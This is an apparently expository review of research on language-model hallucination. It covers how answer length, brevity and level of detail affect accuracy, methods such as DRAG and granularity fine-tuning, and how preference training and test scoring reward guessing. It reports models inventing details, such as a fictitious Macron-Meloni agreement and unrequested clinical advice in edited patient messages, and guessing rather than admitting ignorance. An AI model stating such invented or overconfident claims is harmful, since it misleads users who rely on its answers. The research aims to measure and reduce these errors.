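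Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right on well-known topics and 20% on obscure ones. Half the topics are of each kind, and within a topic each answer is independent of the others. Four correct answers in a row are 81 times as likely on a well-known topic as on an obscure one ($0.6^4$ against $0.2^4$). After four correct answers, then, the topic is almost certainly well known, and the next answer has about a 60% chance of being correct. After three wrong answers, the topic is probably obscure, and the chance is 24%. These invented numbers are very close to the measured ones, even though no error in the example causes another.

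This problem affects Zhao and colleagues' correlation less, because their formula subtracts each answer's own error rate, which removes most of the difference between easy and hard subjects. That may be part of why they found such a weak link between errors.

### Later sentences and the ends of summaries

The share of claims that are supported also tends to fall over the course of a single answer. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found more unsupported claims in later sentences, using a range of models that included GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. This could be because models begin with what they know best.

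Summaries are harder to explain in that way, because the facts are all in the document that the model is summarising. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models write summaries of up to 30% of the length of the original. They divided each summary into fifths and scored how well the document supported the claims in each, from 0 to 1. For Wikipedia articles of 8,000 tokens, two of the models scored as follows:

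| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Scores for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also declined towards the end. Mistral was the exception because, although its last fifth was the weakest at this length, its scores rose from 0.73 at the start to 0.83 at the end with articles of 3,000 tokens. Scores for summaries written by people, which Yang and colleagues took from a set of news articles, dipped in the middle and then recovered, so a weak ending isn't inherent to summaries.

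They suggest the cause is attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the preceding text as it writes. In most of the models, attention shifted from the document to the summary itself as the summary grew, but in Mistral it did not. With so few models, that could be a coincidence. When Llama summarised a document in chunks and then merged the results, the score of the last fifth improved from 0.64 to 0.75.

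### Results from 2026

GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and the evidence on newer models comes mostly from answers whose length the model chose for itself. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on requests from finance, sorted the responses of the Chinese model Kimi K3 into four groups by their number of claims. Between the group with the fewest claims and the group with the most, the share of responses containing an unconfirmed claim rose from 43% to 81%. The share of *claims* that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. ("Unconfirmed" covers both false claims and ones that the checker couldn't verify.)

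Longer responses contained more errors in total, but their error rate per claim was hardly higher. If 4% of claims are unconfirmed and errors are independent, responses with 14 claims would produce the 43%, and responses with 41 claims would produce the 81%. The true numbers of claims per response were probably higher, because the errors were concentrated in certain questions. In every setup, a tenth of the questions accounted for at least 38% of the unconfirmed claims. The error rate may have stayed so flat because an agent that can look up each new fact has less need to rely on what it half remembers.

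*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-5 answering legal questions with the help of a search engine. On European data protection law, GPT-5 made 17.9 claims per answer, and 20.1% of its answers contained a hallucination. On a second set of legal questions, it made 7.5 claims per answer, and 8.33% of its answers contained a hallucination. If errors are independent and answers within each set are about equally long, both results imply an error rate of roughly 1.2% per claim. The number of claims could therefore account for the whole difference.

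*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found a result in the other direction when it compared longer and shorter answers from the same model, with the same settings and retrieved documents. On one set of questions, longer answers kept less closely to the documents (a correlation of −0.56). On two other sets, the correlation was about −0.25, and the samples were too small to rule out chance.

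### Wordy models and accurate models

When different models are compared, those that write longer answers are sometimes more accurate, but this may reflect the models' ability rather than the length of their answers. In the legal study, the GPT-5 system made the most claims per answer and had the lowest share of answers with a hallucination. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers tended to get more questions fully right, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The paper attributes this to ability, since GPT-5.5 came second with one of the shortest answers, about 990 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words, while the experts' reference answers averaged 536. Much of the extra length was headings, background and step-by-step discussion of undisputed points, so word count isn't always a good guide to the number of new claims.

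Short answers can also be inaccurate. On the Arabic questions in *HalluScore* (2026), Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet wrote more than 20 words per answer and tended to add more unsupported details than GPT-5 and o3, which wrote about 8 and 5 words respectively. But o3 had one of the highest rates of factual hallucination in the test, at over 80%, while GPT-5 had the lowest, at 25%.

Jafari and colleagues compared six models and concluded that longer generations are "neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality", though they add that verbosity often reduces precision. On one of their question sets, precision did not fall steadily as the number of claims rose. GPT-4o mini made 1.4 claims for every fact on the reference list and had a precision of 33.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 3.1 claims per fact and had a precision of 24.5%. The other four models made about two claims per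 fact, and their precision ranged from 20.1% to 27.7%. Their conclusion is compatible with the GPT-4o experiment, because a better model can write more than a worse one and still be more accurate, even if each gets less accurate as it writes more.

### Expanding a short reply

Models also add length when they rewrite someone else's text. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) asked four models to make physicians' messages to patients more empathetic without changing the medical content. The 163 messages were replies to men who had had surgery for prostate cancer, and averaged only 66 words. Precision here means the share of medical facts in the edited message that the physician's own message supports, so an added fact can lower precision even if it is medically correct.

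The original messages contained 934 facts, and the four models' edited versions contained between 1,194 and 1,429. The shortest messages grew the most. Mistral 7B's precision was 0.88 on long messages but only 0.65 on short ones. The other two open models were also less precise on short messages, but the gap was smaller. Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length.

So a capable model can expand a short text without inventing much, but how much it invents depends on the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction from "empathic" to "extreme empathic", the number of facts in Gemini's messages rose from 1.45 to 2.41 times the original, and its precision fell from 0.91 to 0.78, which implies roughly four times as many facts that the physician never gave. Gemini's scores may also be too high, because Gemini itself extracted and checked the facts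 for every model.

Two urologists reviewed the 163 messages that Llama 3.1 had edited and flagged 32 for possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies. In 13 of these, the model had recommended a follow-up that the physician hadn't mentioned. In another, it had added that a bicycle seat with more cushioning could help.

### When a shorter answer is worse

A demand for brevity can also cause errors. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 876 questions drawn from satirical or misleading material in English, French and Spanish. About half of the questions came with a neutral instruction, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user". The rest came with an instruction that demanded a concise answer, for example "in a few words". A model passed if it didn't present the satire as fact, and it could do so just by saying that it knew of no such event.

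With the concise instructions, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse, by up to 20%. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large. The other six, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant difference.

One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. No country had such a plan. A good answer has to reject the premise and perhaps explain where the story came from. A model trying to be brief may just name a country, because the question calls for one. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity leaves too little room for the nuance or justification that a correction needs.

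They didn't test that explanation directly, and lack of space can't be the whole reason, since "There is no such plan" is only five words long. The instruction to be brief may instead push a model to answer the question without challenging its premise. The instruction also shortens some models' answers more than others'. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same request for a brief answer shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by only 15%. None of the 17 models in Phare was a reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem before replying, so they could examine a false premise without lengthening the reply.

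Phare measures whether an answer accepts a falsehood, not how many false claims it contains. When a model accepts a falsehood, a longer answer can add more false claims. In Le Jeune and colleagues' example, the model named Italy, then added a confidential agreement called "Colère" between Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni, and cited *Le Monde*. A concise version would have contained one false claim instead of several. The GPT-4o biographies, by contrast, were about real people, so there was usually no false premise to correct, and shorter answers mostly left out the less reliable detail.

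## Are models more precise than their knowledge allows?

Long answers vary in both how many claims they make and how specific those claims are, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of specificity. Questions with a single answer avoid this problem. If a user asks for Einstein's date of birth, a model makes one claim whether it replies "10 March 1879" or "1879". Psychologists have studied how people choose how exact to be since the 1990s, and people also often answer more exactly than their knowledge allows.

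### How people choose a level of detail

Listeners sometimes prefer a specific answer that they know is wrong to a vague one that they know is right. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had participants rank estimates of uncertain quantities. One question, described in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants were given the estimates "140–150" and "50–300" along with the true number, 159, and 90% preferred "140–150".

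That isn't foolish, because "140–150" is a near miss and "50–300" gives almost no information. Yaniv and Foster concluded that people trade accuracy against informativeness. They measure error by dividing the distance between the truth and the middle of the range by the width of the range. This gives 14/10, or 1.4, for "140–150", and 28/2, or 14, for "130–132". The same miss therefore counts as a larger error when the range is narrower. The trade makes most sense for quantities, where a near miss is still useful, whereas a citation to the wrong paper usually isn't.

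People also favor detail when they give estimates. In the 1997 experiments, 43 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges that were supposed to contain the truth 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 43% of the time, and the typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%. A separate group answered the same questions as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and their ranges were about as wide. Yaniv and Foster point out that a listener can judge at once whether an estimate is informative, but usually finds out later whether it was accurate.

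Overconfidence explains some of this, but people may also be unwilling to give a uselessly broad answer. In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) give the example of someone who has no idea when *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* came out. To be 80% sure of being right, this person might have to say "sometime between 1880 and 1970", which few people would say in conversation. Ackerman and Goldsmith propose that people want to give answers that are informative enough and that they are confident enough in. When people know too little to do both, they often give an answer that is more exact than their confidence supports. Being able to say "don't know" lets them avoid the conflict.

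When people know more, they can choose quite well how precise to be. In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) had 40 students answer 40 questions twice, once with a narrow range and once with a broad one, such as two years and ten years for the fall of the Berlin Wall. The students then imagined they were expert witnesses before a government committee and picked which answer to give. The narrow answers were right 32% of the time and the broad ones 75%. The students picked the narrow answer for 41% of the questions, and the answers they picked were right 59% of the time.

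The narrow answer was right half the time when participants picked it, but would have been right only 21% of the time when they picked the broad one, so their choices weren't random. But in a second experiment, in which participants also rated their confidence, they overrated the narrow answers more than the broad ones. On average, they gave their narrow answers a 45% chance of being right, and only 28% were. They gave their broad answers a 71% chance, and 65% were right.

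People also give vaguer answers as they forget. In *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky (2005) gave 72 students a fictitious police interview about an assault and tested different groups immediately, a day later or a week later. The students again chose between an exact answer and a range, this time for details such as the victim's weight.

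| Test | Exact answers that were right | Chosen answers that were right | Chosen answers that were ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 58% | 71% | 43% |
| After a day | 30% | 49% | 61% |
| After a week | 21% | 45% | 75% |

Between the first day and the end of the week, the students' exact answers became noticeably less reliable, but the answers they chose to give hardly did, because they chose ranges more often. They couldn't maintain their initial 71% accuracy, since even the ranges were right only 58% of the time after a day.

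### Questions with several correct answers

A language model can also be reliable about the year of an event but not about the day. In December 2023, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. The replies included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so all three had the right year and the wrong day.

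An ordinary test would mark all three wrong. It would also mark "1958" wrong if the answer key had only the full date. Yona and colleagues therefore built GRANOLA (short for "granularity of labels"), an evaluation in which each question has a list of correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. For 12,452 questions, a model wrote the coarser answers using short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database.

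An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level of the list. Its informativeness is $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$, where $i$ is the level it matches (level 1 is the most specific) and $\lambda$ sets how quickly informativeness falls as the level number rises. A wrong answer or an "I don't know" has an informativeness of zero.

Yona and colleagues tested two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. Accepting the coarser answers raised its accuracy by only about 5 points, because it rarely gave any. It kept giving specific answers, and nearly half of them were wrong. To find out whether the model knew more than this, they developed Decoding with Response Aggregation, or DRAG:

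1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A language model reads all the answers and returns the most specific one that is consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing useful in common.

For Bils, the result should be "1958". If the answers to a question about someone's birthplace are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, the result should be "Germany", although a majority vote would return Hamburg.

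With DRAG, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. Both DRAG and telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure cut the medium-sized PaLM 2's errors from 50% of questions to between 35% and 37%. But with the instruction, the model declined 20% of the questions and gave a correct coarse answer to 5%, while with DRAG it declined 7% and gave a correct coarse answer to 20%. So the model had partial knowledge about many of the questions it would otherwise have declined.

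DRAG also removed some correct detail. By subtraction, the share of questions with a correct answer at the most specific level fell from roughly 45% to 37%. A correct coarse answer is also not always evidence of knowledge. Yona and colleagues note that a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name. Some coarse answers in the dataset give almost no information, such as "a music label" as the answer to which label represents a singer.

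### What a correct year is worth

*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) tested four newer open models on when and where famous people were born and died. The models (LFM2.5, Ministral 3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4) ranged from 1.2 to 31 billion parameters, and none could look anything up. The results therefore don't show how often the strongest current models, or models with web search, give more detail than their knowledge allows.

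Ellinger and Groh cut every full date in Ministral's answers to the date questions down to its year, and accuracy rose from 38.36% to 74.53%. So for about 36% of the questions, the model had the right year but added a day or month that the scoring rejected. Some of these additions may have been correct. If Wikidata gives only a year for someone, the scoring counts any full date as wrong because it can't be verified from the reference.

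Shortening a full date to its year could only raise accuracy or leave it unchanged, because a correct date implies a correct year. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that "1879" would have been a better answer than a full date. When Ellinger and Groh cut the dates given by LFM, the smallest model, down to the century, accuracy rose from 14% to 87%, but few people who ask when someone was born want only the century.

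Ellinger and Groh therefore also use a utility score. A wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0. A correct answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on how far it narrows the possibilities. For a date, they start from a window of 1,000 years and treat a single day, 1/365 of a year, as the finest possible answer. A correct answer that covers $w$ years then scores

$$G = \frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000 \times 365)}.$$

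An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $pG - (1-p)$. Answering is better than abstaining when $p > 1/(1+G)$, which gives the last column below.

| Answer | $w$ in years | Calculation (natural logs) | Score if correct | Confidence needed to beat abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1/365 | 12.81/12.81 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Year | 1 | 6.91/12.81 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Century | 100 | 2.30/12.81 | 0.18 | 85% |

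A model needs more confidence to justify a vague answer than a precise one, because a correct vague answer earns fewer points while a wrong answer loses the same number at every level of detail. LFM's century-level answers were right 87% of the time, which gave them an average score of only about 0.03, hardly better than not answering.

The score penalizes near misses as heavily as large errors. For Einstein's date of birth, "10 March 1879" is four days off and scores −1, the same as "1579" would, which is three centuries off. The people who preferred "140–150" to "50–300" would probably not have given those two answers the same grade.

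### When exact detail is worth the risk

The choice between a day and a year depends on how much an error costs. If a wrong answer costs $c$ instead of 1, the day has the higher expected score when

$$\frac{P(\text{day right})}{P(\text{year right})} > \frac{0.54 + c}{1 + c}.$$

The left side is the chance that the day is right if the year is.

| Cost of an error | The day must be right this often when the year is |
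|---|---|
| 0 | 54% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 4 | 91% |

Ministral's original answers were right about 51% as often as their years (38.36/74.53), so cutting them down to the year was slightly better even with no penalty for errors. For Qwen, the ratio was 73%, so the better option depends on the penalty. With no penalty, its original dates averaged 0.59 points, and the years alone would have averaged about 0.45. With a penalty of 1, the originals averaged 0.20 and the years 0.29. The two options break even at a penalty of about 0.6 points. No single penalty is right for every use, because a wrong date matters more on a visa application than in a pub quiz.

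People respond to such penalties, though not by working out ratios. In a third experiment by Goldsmith and colleagues, students lost one shekel for a wrong answer and earned one for a correct broad answer. A correct narrow answer earned two shekels on half the questions and five on the rest. The students chose the narrow answer for 19% of the two-shekel questions and 29% of the five-shekel ones. To maximise their expected earnings, they should have compared their confidence in the two answers, but that rule predicted 76% of their choices. A simpler rule, under which they gave the narrow answer whenever their confidence in it passed a threshold, predicted about 90%. The threshold was 74% for two-shekel questions and 58% for five-shekel ones.

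### Training a model on what its answers share

DRAG needs many answers to produce one. Ellinger and Groh wanted a model to give the right level of detail directly, so they trained each model on what its own repeated answers had in common:

1. The model answers each question 20 times.
2. A program converts each date or place into a chain of coarser values, such as 10 March 1879, March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century.
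3. The program picks the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers share. If the answers disagree on the day and month of Einstein's birth but agree on the year, it picks 1879.
4. The researchers rewrite the model's own answers to state that value and fine-tune the model on them (a short round of further training). If no value reaches 16, the training answer is "I don't know".

No step checks whether the shared value is true. The aim is to teach the model how specific to be without teaching it new facts. The training answers therefore differed between models. Gemma's included 1,318 exact days and 105 "I don't know" answers, while LFM's included 89 and 748.

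The training also included a small set of GRANOLA questions on other subjects. For these, the researchers tested whether a model rated the correct answer as more likely than 20 wrong ones. They trained it on the most specific level at which it passed, provided it also passed at every coarser level.

After training, all four models got more dates right, with gains from 9 points for Qwen to 42 for LFM. The utility scores, multiplied by 100, allow a fairer comparison:

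| Questions | Original | Prompt for suitable detail | DRAG | Best fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | −74 | −74 | −36 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministral, dates | −24 | −20 | −33 | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen, dates | 20 | 22 | 36 | 29 | 38 |
| Gemma, dates | −3 | 7 | 20 | 30 | 16 |
| LFM, places | −34 | −33 | −35 | −8 | 10 |
| Ministral, places | −12 | −25 | 17 | −4 | 5 |
| Qwen, places | −19 | −17 | 18 | −8 | 12 |
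| Gemma, places | 19 | 33 | 20 | 19 | 17 |

The prompt's instructions were to give a broader answer when unsure of the details, and to say "I don't know" when unsure of even the broader answer. They made little difference to the three smaller models on questions about dates. The "best fixed level" reduces every answer to the same level of detail, such as the year or the country. Ellinger and Groh chose that level after seeing which scored best on the test questions, so it is a demanding comparison.

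Training beat the best fixed level in all six comparisons for the three smaller models, but only three of the wins were clearly larger than chance would explain: Ministral on dates, and LFM and Qwen on places. DRAG did better than training on places for Ministral and Qwen, though the difference for Qwen could be chance. For Gemma, training lost by more than chance would explain on both dates and places. On dates, it scored 16, while cutting dates down to the year scored 30. On places, it scored 17, slightly below the original model, while the prompt scored 33.

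Extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. When Ellinger and Groh trained LFM on rewritten versions of its single most likely answers, with the detail left in, it did slightly worse than before.

### Less detail or fewer answers?

A model can improve its utility score by giving coarser answers or by abstaining more. Ellinger and Groh also report the scores with no penalty for errors, and the difference between the two scores gives the share of wrong answers. The table shows what happened to two of the models, worked out from this difference.

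| Questions | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | No answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, dates | 38% → 70% | 61% → 10% | 0% → 20% |
| Ministral, places | 44% → 32% | 56% → 6% | 0% → 62% |
| Gemma, dates | 50% → 63% | 48% → 36% | 2% → 2% |

Ministral's results on dates are the best evidence for the method. Wrong answers almost disappeared, and the score rose from 37.5 to 40.0 even with no penalty for errors. The model lost some correct exact dates but gained more from correct years, decades and centuries.

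On places, Ministral mostly stopped answering. Its correct answers also became vague, with an average score of about 0.35, where naming a continent scores 0.18 and naming a country scores 0.51. Scored with no penalty for errors, Ministral fell from 44 to 11, and the other three models also fell. The case for training these models to give less detail about places therefore depends on how much wrong answers matter.

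Ellinger and Groh also tested the trained models on four kinds of question left out of the training, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married, and again accepted coarser answers. LFM originally named Jean Racine as the author of the *Henriade*, which Voltaire wrote, but after training it said only that the author was French. Qwen's accuracy on these questions rose from 20% to 53%, but on 19% of the questions its correct answer was no more specific than a stock reply like "written by an author". The models had still learned something about their own uncertainty. On these questions and two other test sets, all four coarsened their answers more often when the original model had been less confident.

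### When the samples agree on a falsehood

A model's sampled answers can all agree and still be false. All 20 of Gemma's answers gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893. After training that included no questions about Urey, the model left out the day and month but still gave the wrong year. All 20 of the original model's answers also gave Nairobi as the place where Jomo Kenyatta died, but he died in Mombasa. A method that looks only for disagreement can't detect such errors, and DRAG has the same weakness.

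This may be why Gemma gained less from the training. The model often gave the same specific answer every time, so the procedure left most of its detail in place, and 36% of its dates were still wrong afterwards. Cutting every date down to the year worked better because it removed all the days, true or false, no matter how consistent the model's answers were.

On the four new kinds of question, the training made Gemma more willing to guess. It declined under 3% of the questions, compared with about half before training. The share it got wrong rose from 24% to 61%, and the share it got right rose from 25% to 36%. Ellinger and Groh also compared the two models question by question, ranking a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error. The original model did better on 1,103 questions, and on 916 of those it abstained while the trained model gave a wrong answer.

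Ellinger and Groh suggest that their threshold of 16 out of 20 may have encouraged Gemma to answer despite some disagreement, but they didn't retrain it with a stricter one. The choice of subjects may also have contributed. Almost all the training questions were about famous people, whom Gemma knew well, so it saw very few examples where the right answer was "I don't know".

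## Does training for helpful answers teach models to add details they do not know?

Ellinger and Groh had to train models to leave out details that the models couldn't reliably get right. The models may have learned to include such details earlier, when developers trained them to be assistants.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge, but it doesn't yet answer questions reliably. Developers then usually add two stages of training. In *imitation*, or supervised fine-tuning, they pair instructions with good answers, often written by people, and adjust the model to make the words of those answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many researchers use a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning, direct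 preference optimization (DPO), which needs only pairs of answers. For each pair, it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

Both stages of training can encourage a model to add details it doesn't know. The good human answers it is trained to imitate may contain facts it never learned, and a grader may like a detailed answer without checking it. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *FLAME*.

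### Examples with unfamiliar facts

Suppose a model is trained on an example answer that lists an obscure geologist's books. If the model has never come across those titles, the example may mostly teach it that biographies of geologists include book titles. It may then invent titles when asked about another geologist.

To test this, Lin and colleagues had Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, write biographies of 500 people, both from memory and with retrieved documents. They trained the model on these texts and tested it on 183 other people. The table shows factual precision and the average numbers of supported and unsupported claims.

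| Llama-2 7B | Precision | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Before training, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitating biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO preferring its more precise biographies from memory | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

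The documents made the biographies much more accurate, but training on those biographies made the model less accurate, slightly with imitation and substantially with DPO. A plausible reason is that the DPO pairs consistently favoured the kind of detail the documents had supplied, while the trained model had to write without documents.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found a larger effect of imitation on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Each answer counts as one claim, so length can't explain the effect. Mistral-7B got 68.3% of the questions right originally and 44.2% after training on correct answers. When the researchers instead trained it on those of its own answers that matched the reference, it declined 19% of the questions and got 72.9% of the rest right.

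Training on correct answers isn't always harmful, though. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the most specific correct answers to 3,000 questions, and its accuracy on TriviaQA hardly changed (53.5% before, 54.7% after). The two experiments used different models and training data, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

### Training on what the model believes

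If unfamiliar facts cause the problem, one remedy is to train a model only on claims that it already seems to believe. The researchers behind *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tried this on biographies:

1. The model writes ten biographies of each person, and a language model splits them into claims.
2. A small classifier reads the first model's internal activity as it processes each claim, and predicts whether the claim is true. The researchers trained this classifier on claims about other people.
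3. They discard the claims that the classifier rejects and have another model merge the rest into a paragraph.
4. They fine-tune the original model on these paragraphs. If no claim survives, the training answer is a refusal.

They compared this with other training texts, keeping the number of claims per text equal. For Mistral-7B, the results were:

| Training text | Precision | Claims per biography | Refusals |
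|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own claims, chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own claims that the classifier accepts | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on the claims the classifier chose gave the best result, although Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the claims in that text. But choosing claims at random gave about half of the improvement, so writing less and refusing more probably account for much of it. Multiplying precision by the number of claims gives about 19 supported claims per biography before training and 8 after. Unsupported claims fell from about 44 to 2.5.

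The remaining claims were also less specific. Where the classifier's judgments about the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer didn't match Wikipedia, it accepted claims such as "Von Raumer died" and "Raumer published books" but rejected the claim that he became a professor at the University of Halle, which Wikipedia supports. So the method taught the model to make less specific claims, though nobody had designed it to.

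Two people rated 100 of the trained model's biographies for detail, ignoring accuracy, on a scale from 0 (nothing useful) to 2 (many details). The average was 0.95. One biography that scored 0 read "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." The researchers conclude that the trained model is vaguer than the original. The raters didn't score the original's biographies, but the drop from 63 claims to about 10 supports this conclusion.

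### Rewards that favour detail

For their main experiment, Lin and colleagues put the much larger Llama-2 70B through both stages. They first trained it to imitate human answers to 3,200 instructions. They then had it write several answers to each of many further instructions and judge those answers itself. Its judgements, which favoured longer, more detailed answers, served as the preference data for DPO.

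| Llama-2 70B, biographies | Precision | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After imitation | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After imitation and DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| After FLAME | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Meta's own chat version | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Standard training added 9 supported claims and more than 21 unsupported ones to Llama-2's biographies. At each stage, only about 30% of the added claims had support, compared with 53% of the base model's claims. In Zhao and colleagues' length experiment, about 90% of GPT-4o's extra claims were accurate, so Llama-2 went much further beyond what it knew than GPT-4o did. The comparison with the base model is a little unfair because its prompt included five example biographies, which may have kept its answers short.

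After DPO, the number of unsupported claims per answer rose on two sets of questions, but their share rose on only one. On 241 factual questions from a general test of helpfulness, precision (the share of claims that were supported) rose from 38.6% to 41.6%. On another 141 questions, it fell slightly, from 54.4% to 52.9%.

Users might still prefer the model after DPO. A GPT-4 judge comparing answers to 805 instructions chose it over the imitation-only model 72.9% of the time. Its answers to those instructions were also 64% longer.

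FLAME changes both stages, but only for instructions that call for facts. In the imitation stage, it replaces the human answers with ones that the base model wrote. In the DPO stage, it adds pairs in which the preferred answer has higher factual precision. The resulting model made fewer unsupported claims and slightly more supported ones than the model with standard training, and the GPT-4 judge rated the two about equally helpful. It gave less detail about the obscure Marianne McAndrew but still wrote at length about the better-known Ji Sung. However, it made twice as many unsupported claims as the base model.

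The same problem appears in newer open models. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) applied standard DPO to seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if GPT-4o-mini scored its factuality below 5 out of 10. DPO raised the share of hallucinations in five of the models, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B.

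Their alternative, F-DPO, starts by labelling each answer as factual or not. If the preferred answer isn't factual and the other one is, it swaps them. It also makes a larger demand on pairs where only the preferred answer is factual. Let $m$ be how far training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the other one. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big),$$

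where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary DPO. A larger $\lambda$ means that the model must favour the factual answer more strongly to reach the same loss.

F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate below the original model's in six of the seven cases, including Qwen2-7B, where it fell to 8.2%. Swapping the misordered pairs without adding the extra term lowered that model's rate to 17.6%, which suggests that preferences for inaccurate answers had caused the increase. These results come from prompts similar to the training data. F-DPO made little difference on AlpacaEval, a separate set where most models already had low rates.

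The training labels also mix truth with detail. The AI judge had instructions to label an answer as not factual if it was vague, incomplete or impossible to verify. An honest but less specific answer, such as "in 1879", could therefore get the same label as a wrong date. The evaluation scores have a similar problem. In one case, GPT-4o-mini gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that complied with a request to plan how to break an agency's encryption, and 9 to a refusal. Because Chaduvula and colleagues labelled whole answers and didn't count claims, we can't tell from their results whether F-DPO made details more accurate or just removed them.

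### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also want models to do well on standard tests, most of which encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that this incentive helps false answers survive the later stages of training.

Some of the errors begin earlier, when the model learns to predict text. For example, a model can't work out a birthday from other facts, because birthdays follow no pattern. The paper argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

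Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know these dates. But under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. So even a blind guess at the date has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

The same marking discourages imprecise answers, since "Sometime in autumn" gets no credit if the answer key requires a date. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, none of them in autumn, when Kalai's birthday falls.

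They propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, whereas ordinary marking would give it an expected 0.6 points for the same guess.

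This scoring rule sets when a model should answer, but not how exact the answer should be. If a year and a full date earn the same point, the year is always the safer choice. If only the full date counts, a model that can reliably give only the year should decline. Ellinger and Groh's utility score avoids both problems by giving partial credit for coarser answers.

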